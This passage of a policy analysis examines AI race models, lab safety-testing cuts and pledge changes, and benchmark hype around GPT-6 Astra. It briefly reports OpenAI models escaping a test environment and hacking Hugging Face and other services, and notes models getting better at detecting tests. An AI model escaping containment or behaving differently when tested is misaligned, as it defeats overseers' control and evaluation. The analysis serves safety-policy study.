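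States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, because the weaker one has little hope of catching up and the stronger one can be careful without much risk of losing. But states that learn they are close together cut safety drastically, since a small gain in performance may decide the race. The decisiveness of performance, d, matters most to states that are level. At a tie, a small gain in performance raises the chance of winning by d/4 times the gain, so halving d halves the incentive to cut safety. States that know they are level therefore quickly become more careful as d falls.

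When states know only their own capabilities, they respond more slowly. A weak state will take risks in the hope that its rival is weak too, and it may win if luck plays a large part in the race. If capabilities were public, it might see that the gap was too wide to justify the risk. Whether or not capabilities are public, more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which the race unfolds over time, and a wider capability gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. If that is right, telling a bitter rival that it is far behind could make it more reckless.

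Models of innovation contests also deal with what competitors learn from one another. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite one such model, *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019), to support the claims that competitors who discover they are far behind may give up and that even a proof-of-concept demonstration can increase competition. A single announcement could have both effects. A company that reveals an early success shows its rivals that they are behind, but also that the goal is within reach, which may draw in companies that had not been trying.

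Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with weapons and space programmes. In 1957 the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles. American officials couldn't check the claim, believed they were far behind and built missiles rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet Union was only slightly ahead in space when it publicly demonstrated its capability by launching Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States hurried a satellite into orbit in January 1958. These examples fit the model, but there is only one for each combination of how far apart the rivals are and what they know about each other. A larger missile force also doesn't show how much safety anyone gave up to build it.

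Publishing a method could also change the decisiveness of a race, which the model treats as fixed and known to both sides. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a technology improves on an existing one. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the American project could forecast fairly accurately how long the rest of the work would take. A published AI training recipe might similarly make it clearer how extra chips and researchers translate into results. This would usually make the race more dangerous, even if nobody learned more about who was ahead.

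### When the loser's system can also cause a disaster

Both models initially assume that only the winner's technology can go wrong. That is optimistic for AI, where a company in second place may also be running a powerful system. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore consider a version in which overall safety is a weighted average of the two states' safety levels, with the winner's weight, w, between 0.5 and 1.

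Safety then becomes a public good, because each state bears the whole burden of its own precautions while its rival shares the benefit. When neither state knows any capability, the safety level falls to w + (1 − w)(1 − e) times its previous value, unless the states can achieve complete safety anyway. If the two states matter equally (w = 1/2) and enmity (e) is 1, each makes half its previous effort. The loser also tends to be the weaker state, which has more reason to take risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues find in simulations that the danger grows in the same way under public information.

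A published method can give a struggling competitor a system powerful enough to be dangerous. Even if the careful leader wins, the world is then exposed to its rival's mistakes as well. The leader also has less reason to be careful, because its own precautions cover a smaller share of the risk.

### More companies, more money

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the model, each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is spread over more companies, more of it goes to speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to end in disaster when it does.

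The model also has a critical number of companies, above which the expected value of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative for each company. The companies race even above that number. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating AGI as an investment that companies can make now or later. It finds a "suicide region" where competition forces companies to invest as fast as possible at an expected loss.

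Extra resources for every company always make AGI arrive sooner, but their effect on danger reverses at the critical number of companies. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because each then has enough for both speed and precautions.

A published method that makes training cheaper is like extra resources for everyone who can use it. It might do little harm in an industry of two or three companies and a lot in an industry of twenty. Cheaper training also makes it easier for new companies to enter, so the method might turn the smaller industry into the larger one. These are extrapolations from the model, which wasn't built to study publication.

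Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that some kinds of disclosure can help. If a company can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, which may leave all of them better off. The commitment works only if rivals can see it and believe it. Publishing a safety plan with evidence that the company is following it might therefore reduce the risk, but publishing a test score does not.

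### Races in which rivals can respond

The models of Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are static, meaning each competitor makes one decision and cannot react to what a rival does next. Visible progress may be more useful when competitors can respond, because each can slow down on condition that the others do.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. The further the leading company goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Past a certain point, each would rather stop if the other did. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain limit, since a company that stops there knows its rival will notice and follow. If news of a stop takes too long to arrive, there are equilibria in which both companies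 race forever and disaster is certain.

Faster news about a rival can also backfire when each company suspects that the other may be irrational and never stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of trust, better transparency can at first destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early. Each company prefers to stop second because it loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. Transparency helps again only once companies get this news quickly enough to remove the advantage of waiting.

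In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let companies pause and restart. Each company chooses a speed between 0 and 1 while safety research advances at a slower, fixed speed g. Disaster is possible only while the leading company's capability is ahead of safety research. A company's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises.

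The outcome depends on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single effective hazard rate. If this rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing, in which both companies keep to the speed of safety research, can't last, because either would gain by racing. If it is above (1 − g)α, unconditional racing can't last, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. Between the two values, both patterns are stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1.

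In one example from the middle range, a leader facing a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.3448 if it races too, and 0.3396 if it first lets the rival catch up. The leader therefore races, even though the difference is only about 1.5% and both companies would do better if they paced together.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a company's progress stays hidden for a fixed delay L, until it releases a model. The company can then race unnoticed and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds. In the middle range, if the hazard rate also stays below (1 − g)α however far the companies go, they can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before release, for example by having outside evaluators work inside the company.

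A different kind of uncertainty, about relative capability, may help an agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries deciding whether to join a moratorium on superintelligence, and notes that the moratorium is stable in more cases when this uncertainty is greater. This may be compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's finding. A country that doesn't know whether it would win a race has a reason to agree not to race, but it still needs to know whether its rival is keeping the agreement.

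This difference affects what is worth publishing. An evaluator could confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed pace without releasing the company's methods, and perhaps without revealing exactly how far it had got. A public test score shows the company's rank but may reveal nothing about what the company is doing with a stronger, unreleased system.

### People in an experimental race

There is little direct evidence on whether people behave as the models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company competing against one other company. In every round, each company chose either Safe development, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it forward 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff.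 The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, and players who tied shared it. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

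Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main predictions in advance, and the data did not support them. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% played Unsafe about as often as those facing 60% (standardised difference −0.03). People's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, did play Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation.

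The findings about competition come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices made after the opening round. The clearest finding is that people copied their opponents. The odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the opponent had just done so, depending on the statistical model. But when the analysis gave each pair its own baseline, the figure fell to about 1.3 times and narrowly missed statistical significance, so some of the larger effect may come from pairs that chose Unsafe often throughout.

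The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the analysis left out the participant's opening move. After a participant's own Unsafe choice, a larger lead was instead associated with slightly more Unsafe play. In the simpler analysis that ignored these combinations, players who were ahead also chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference wasn't significant at the usual level.

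The experiment doesn't test disclosure, because every participant could always see the opponent's last move and progress. To test it, researchers would have to hide the opponent's position from some pairs and show it to others. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who suffered it, while the catastrophes in the models hurt everyone. Still, the copying result suggests that seeing a rival's choices could be as important as seeing its rank. If so, announcing that a company had shortened its safety testing might do more harm than announcing that it was ahead.

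### What the models leave out

In the static models, public information changes what teams know about one another's capability but not the capability itself. A real paper often changes both. Suppose a leader with a gap of 0.8 over its rival publishes a method that reduces the gap to 0.3. With enmity at 1 and capabilities already public, the leader's safety level falls from 0.8 to 0.3, and the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 70%. This example formalizes the worry that publishing methods shrinks the lead a careful developer needs. The added risk can easily outweigh any benefit from letting competitors know where they stand.

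The models also assume that information is accurate, so competitors never have to work out how much of an announcement to believe. Real companies may exaggerate their results, for example by choosing a flattering test, to attract investors or discourage competitors, though the Soviet missile claims show that a bluff can backfire. Companies may also hide results to avoid provoking a response.

Disclosure happens once in the static models, whereas AI companies announce new results every few weeks. A competitor that learns today that it is far behind may keep working because it expects to learn next month that the gap has closed. Fudenberg and Koh allow companies to react over time, but they fix how quickly news arrives and don't let companies choose what to announce or when.

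The models also mostly leave out regulation. In the simple race, a law that held every competitor to a minimum safety level would limit the risk to 1 minus that minimum, whatever the teams knew about one another, so disclosure would matter less. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed liability could also deter companies from deploying unsafe systems. No court could collect damages after an extinction, but the paper argues that the same alignment failures also cause smaller disasters for which a company could still be sued.

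The largest practical problem is that nobody has measured enmity, decisiveness or the importance of capability for the AI industry, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness in particular is hard to quantify. Because these values determine whether publicity helps or hurts, a developer can't use the formulas to calculate the effect of its next announcement. It can use them to work out what it would need to know: whether its rivals are already close, whether a small advantage would settle the race, and whether the announcement would also help those rivals catch up.

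## Whether developers cut safety work when rivals announce progress

In the race models, a developer that learns a rival is close behind spends less on safety to stay ahead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) claims that, in practice, races press developers to deploy systems before testing them adequately. In the online experiment on imagined companies, players showed some tendency to copy an opponent's unsafe moves, but real companies also have to worry about their reputations, investors and governments.

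Confirming that a real company cut safety work because of a rival's announcement requires knowing what the rival announced, what safety work the company then dropped, and whether anyone inside the company connects the two. Hardly any documented case includes all three.

### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Google saw the chatbot as a threat to its search business, according to New York Times reporting cited in Engadget's *Google may soon demo an AI Search chatbot amid pressure from ChatGPT*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red", and the company prepared to show at least 20 AI products during 2023. AI News (2023), also citing the Times, reports that Pichai invited Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, back for meetings on AI strategy.

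The evidence about safety work comes from an internal Google presentation that the Times reviewed. The forum post *Google will recalibrate the risk of releasing AI* quotes the newspaper's account. Google set up a fast-track process, the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who try to ensure its technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products more quickly. It also planned to find ways for development teams to conduct their own reviews, and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in a release.

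Google's presentation is the clearest evidence of a company responding to a rival, because the trigger is known and the document is the company's own. But the reviews it describes concerned fairness and ethics rather than catastrophic risk. The presentation also describes plans, so it doesn't show that Google dropped a particular test or released something its reviewers would otherwise have stopped.

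The release of ChatGPT triggered Google's response by showing that the public wanted a large language model product. A paper or a test score could not have shown that demand nearly as well. Google already had good evidence that such models worked, since its sister company DeepMind had built a better model than GPT-3 two years before ChatGPT came out.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed the company's new evaluations for catastrophic risk into a single week. OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date, and three people familiar with the matter said that some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry. Before the testing began, the company had invited employees to a launch party.

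OpenAI partly confirmed the story. A representative of the team in charge of the tests agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the company was rethinking its approach. He thought, though, that a week had been enough to complete the tests. He also described rehearsals before the model was ready, human evaluators on standby in several cities, and an agreement with executives to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners.

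OpenAI compressed the tests but didn't skip them, and the employees who complained had expected the model to pass anyway. Nobody in the article says that a rival's announcement determined the launch date. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned that February, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. Competition could cause that pattern, but so could ordinary commercial deadlines.

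In April 2025, the Financial Times reported a broader cut in OpenAI's safety testing. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, says testing time fell from months to days. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter and found that testing had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testing now sometimes lasted under a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023.

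Accounts of the report differ on the cause. City AM says OpenAI was trying to outrun Google, Meta and xAI. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) points to open-weight models from companies such as DeepSeek. A person quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* blames growing demand, which made OpenAI want to release its technology faster.

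If DeepSeek was the cause, this case would come close to being an effect of publication, because DeepSeek had released R1's method and weights three months earlier. But that explanation comes from a secondhand summary of anonymous sources, which is weak evidence.

Some of the shortening may also have a more innocent explanation. Four days after the report, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous capabilities. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and was building automated tests to keep up. When Obsolete, an AI newsletter, asked about the shorter tests, an OpenAI spokesperson referred it to this framework. A small update to a model that has already passed may need less testing than GPT-4 did, so six months isn't a fair baseline for every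 release. However, one current tester called the new schedule reckless, and smaller updates don't explain that criticism.

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported the same complaint from some outside testers, who said they were getting days with a model instead of weeks. Competition was only part of the problem, because tests had also become expensive to build and run, several groups often had to share one limited connection to a model, and models were getting better at detecting tests. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, thought the testing periods were short because companies grant access voluntarily and testers have to stay on good terms with them. If he is right, a company with no rivals might be just as unwilling to wait.

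Testing time before release is also becoming a poorer measure of safety work. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a smart, misaligned model can do harm before release, during training or internal evaluation. If he is right, a company that spent longer testing finished models but neglected the earlier stages would not be much safer.

### Clauses that let a developer follow its rivals down

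Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism.

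The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once one dangerous system is available, a second may add little danger, so almost any relaxation can seem small by comparison. The promise to stay more protective than the rival also allows large cuts to safeguards. If two developers have safeguards rated 9 and 8 out of 10, and a third releases a system with safeguards rated 3, the first two could both drop to 4 and still keep the promise.

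The promise of a public announcement may be the most useful part of the clause, because outsiders would at least learn that OpenAI had lowered its standards and could argue about it. The clause may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had a similar exit, which widened over time according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was advancing so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic also promised to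 press the US government to regulate in such a case.

OpenAI's clause applies only when a rival releases a system. Anthropic's second version could have applied earlier, since a test result from an unreleased model might have shown that a rival was about to cross a threshold.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Before February 2026, Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they didn't. Anthropic removed this commitment in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), citing a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

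Anthropic officially gave competition as one of its reasons for easing its safety restrictions, which is better evidence of motive than any of the reports on OpenAI's testing. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

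Yet Anthropic wrote in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It was preparing for rivals that might race ahead without strong protections, and it didn't name a paper, test score or product that had changed its mind. Judging by the models, expecting rivals to cut corners can be enough to give a company a reason to weaken its own promises before they do.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its post announcing the change. Its models had approached some danger thresholds without clearly crossing them, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. For biological weapons, it had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. It also said that the political climate was hostile to regulation and that some safeguards were beyond what any company could build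 alone. The research organisation RAND had judged the strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible", a problem that even a company with no competitors would have had.

Anthropic cut a promise about what it would do in the future. Williams and Freund point out that it kept every safeguard already in place, but that security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its weights became a recommendation for the whole industry. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They worry about this less than some critics do, partly because they had doubted that the company would ever pause. The old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. In its April notes on the policy, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

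The third version also added commitments that depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons or AI. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it promises to delay until it matches them. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to try seriously to match it, but not necessarily to delay. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists these commitments in its contents.

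Under these rules, a rival's disclosure could directly change Anthropic's obligations to the public. If a competitor announced a comparable model, Anthropic's duty to delay as the leader could end, even if the model was unreleased and the announcement revealed no method. Convincing evidence that every competitor had strong safeguards could create a duty to delay. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues drew much the same distinction between revealing progress and revealing caution. In their model, revealing a credible commitment to caution helps.

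However, the duty that comes with a lead may rarely apply. In early 2026, the top companies' public test scores were so close that none could easily have claimed clear evidence of a lead.

### Slowing down while rivals carry on

Companies have also slowed down when one might expect a race to speed them up. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for the second time in four weeks to run more safety tests, because it could not recall the weights after releasing them. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* notes that the Chinese company Moonshot introduced a competing model, Kimi K2, the same week.

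The larger example came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to deploy. It used the two-week pause to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Smaller runs continued under stricter controls.

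Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links the pause to the breach and to preliminary evidence that Astra, the company's next major model, might be close to the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. Astra had played no part in the breach. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

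Neither reason for the pause involved a rival showing restraint. OpenAI's own rules may have had some influence, because its 2025 framework requires safeguards during development, not just before release, once a system reaches the Critical level. The influence of those rules is hard to separate from embarrassment over the breach or fear of another one. A source told Axios that the incident had started a broader shift in how AI laboratories thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

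The pause doesn't refute the race models, because it was short and partial. Even a complete stop of two weeks would have used up only a quarter of a two-month lead. A company that is unwilling to pause for the six months Bostrom imagined could still spend two weeks repairing its security, particularly if another breach would harm it more than the delay.

This is also why some people wanted coordinated action. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause". He wanted governments to stop the creation of superhuman, autonomous systems. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked more narrowly for stronger shared standards on how companies build and secure their test environments. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic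 and Google DeepMind had suggested earlier in the year that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

The executives' argument fits the theory, but companies can also use it to excuse themselves from acting alone. OpenAI's pause is a counterexample, at least for delays of a few weeks, though the executives may well be right about longer ones.

### Papers, scores or products?

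| Case | Trigger on record | Kind of trigger | Evidence of motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google speeds up reviews, 2022–23 | ChatGPT | Rival's product | Internal presentation reported in the press |
| OpenAI squeezes GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Launch date set by OpenAI's leaders | No rival named | OpenAI confirms the squeeze but not a competitive motive |
| OpenAI shortens tests, 2025 | Competition or demand | Probably products, possibly DeepSeek's open release | Anonymous sources |
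| Anthropic drops its pledge, 2026 | Expected behaviour of rivals, among other reasons | No single event | Company's own statements |
| OpenAI pauses training, 2026 | Security breach and Astra's hacking ability | Incident and internal findings | Company's own statements |

No research paper or test score was documented as the trigger in any of these cases, except perhaps for the shorter tests of 2025, if DeepSeek's release caused them. Google's is the only case with good evidence that a company responded directly to a particular rival, and that evidence shows faster reviews, not that anyone dropped a specific test.

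Part of the explanation may be that products create deadlines. A company that wants to launch before a competitor has to decide whether the tests can finish in time. A competitor's paper seldom forces such a decision on a particular day, but it might lead managers to move a few researchers from safety to capabilities over several months. Journalists would find that harder to notice, and the managers might not describe it as a response to the paper even in private. The absence of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that papers don't lead developers to cut safety work.

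Papers can also influence developers through the products they make possible. OpenAI built ChatGPT on the design in Google's transformer paper, and ChatGPT then led Google to plan riskier releases. The paper was only one cause of that decision, since OpenAI also needed money, computing power and years of further research to build ChatGPT. But a record that lists only the immediate trigger, the product, leaves out the paper's role.

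## How published results feed hype, and what hype does to risk

Many people who react to an AI result will never train a model, including investors deciding whether to fund a company, managers deciding whether to buy its software, and students deciding what to study. Most of them learn of the result from an announcement or a news story rather than a paper.

Excitement about a result becomes hype when people expect more than the evidence supports and act on those expectations. One result can easily produce both justified excitement and hype, because a real advance makes exaggerated claims about it believable.

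### From a result to a promise

The meaning of a test score depends on details such as which settings the researchers used and what they compared it with. A company can fit few of these details into the opening of its announcement, and a journalist summarising the announcement can fit fewer. Readers may therefore be more confident in the result than the people who ran the test. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a similar pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of missile guidance. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how uncertain the figures were, while officials who relied on them had fewer doubts.

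Some of the exaggeration in news about research already appears in the press releases. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the papers behind them and the resulting news stories. About a third of the releases made a causal claim stronger than the paper's. When a release did this, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. The study covers health research and can't prove that the releases caused the newspapers' errors.

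Researchers can also overstate results in the papers themselves. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran et al., 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared AI with doctors. In 61 of them, the abstract claimed that the AI did at least as well as the doctors, but only six of the 81 studies had tested the AI in a real clinical setting.

When people believe an exaggerated account, some of their actions help make it come true. Sociologists who study expectations of technology treat them as causes as well as forecasts. In *Promising Technology* (1993), Harro van Lente described how a promise turns into an obligation. Researchers promise a capability to win funding, funders build the promise into their plans, and the researchers then have to deliver. Competitors join in because they fear the promise will come true without them. Similarly, Moore's law began in 1965 as an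 observation about how many components fit on a chip and became a schedule that chip makers felt bound to keep.

This kind of obligation can make it harder for an AI developer to pause. Suppose a company has told investors that AGI is close and has signed contracts for data centres on that basis. Stopping for six months to work on controls would break those promises, even if no rival was near enough to overtake it. The formal race models concern pressure from rivals, so they leave out such obligations.

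Publicity can also raise risk without any exaggeration. Bostrom's 2011 paper on information hazards describes an attention hazard, in which drawing attention to an idea or fact increases risk even if people already knew it. He imagines an adversary choosing among countless ways to do harm. If everyone is discussing defences against viruses, the adversary learns that viruses are a promising place to look. A company planning its research similarly has to choose among many options, and heavy coverage of one approach may draw it to that approach months after the paper that introduced it came out.

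### Two scores on one day

One test result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, launched on 3 September 2026, shows these steps unusually clearly. In the test, ARC-AGI-3, an AI plays small turn-based games without being told the rules or the aim. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs the test, chose games that people can solve. On launch day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

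The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's memory features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

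ARC Prize ran both versions at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The memory features mattered far more than the effort setting. Astra did much better with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than it did at maximum effort without the adapter. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

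Both scores are accurate. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it. OpenAI had argued for its own set-up five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game with those settings, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI has a reasonable case, since people who use these models for long tasks don't normally want the models' reasoning discarded after every step.

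The trouble began with how OpenAI compared Astra with other models. The company claimed in the opening of its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Further down, a table compared this score with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote disclosed that Astra had run in OpenAI's harness, but the table left out the 62.7%.

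According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the comparison between Astra and Sol mixed two different tests. The outlet reports that the comparison "ran widely", though it gives no count, and admits printing it without the caveat. Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol on the Standard harness, but the mixed comparison made the difference look like thirteen times. If OpenAI's settings would also have tripled Sol's score, Sol would have reached roughly 23% in a set-up like Astra's, and Astra's improvement would still be very large.

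Journalists also had to work with figures that kept changing. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the post. Astra's reported rate of false statements on an internal test fell from 4.2% to 2% on the day of the launch and later went back to 4.2%. The reported score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a mathematics test dropped from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Some changes favoured Anthropic, whose scores on a health test went up.

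OpenAI told Forlini that such scores vary by a few percentage points between runs and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", or running a test under different conditions to get the highest score. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on such tests at Snorkel AI, thought last-minute changes were normal but wanted companies to explain them.

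The ARC-AGI-3 score had changed too, from 98.6% in a draft that OpenAI gave reporters to about 99.9% in the published post. ARC Prize's results suggest the change was innocent, since the two figures match Astra's scores at maximum and high effort, and OpenAI's stated policy was to report the best score at any effort.

### How a belief became an announcement

Coverage of the launch also simplified a claim about AGI. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended his briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported the company's view as being that Astra "likely marks the onset" of AGI. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* said OpenAI claimed that the model "marks the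 arrival" of AGI.

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI had made no such formal claim in its launch materials. Still, the headlines were probably no surprise to Brockman. Days earlier, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI at best "an irrelevant marketing term".

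ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the test, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize also expects a future AGI to solve them in the Standard harness, where Astra still missed more than a third of the available score.

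OpenAI's post quoted ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, saying that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". He was talking about efficiency. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. This is striking because ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than machines. But readers could easily take "human parity" to mean something much broader.

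Several outlets printed both scores, and Business Standard advised readers that the 99.9% should always come with its caveat. Some of the corrections went too far. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* called the adapter "inaccessible to rival developers" and reported warnings that Astra's scores depended on "heavy prompt optimization". According to The Next Web, the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, and Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to solving every level. Evidently, OpenAI's competitors could also gain from better software.

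The result justified excitement about how well an AI can learn unfamiliar games, particularly when it can keep its reasoning, but not the belief that AI had become generally intelligent on 3 September.

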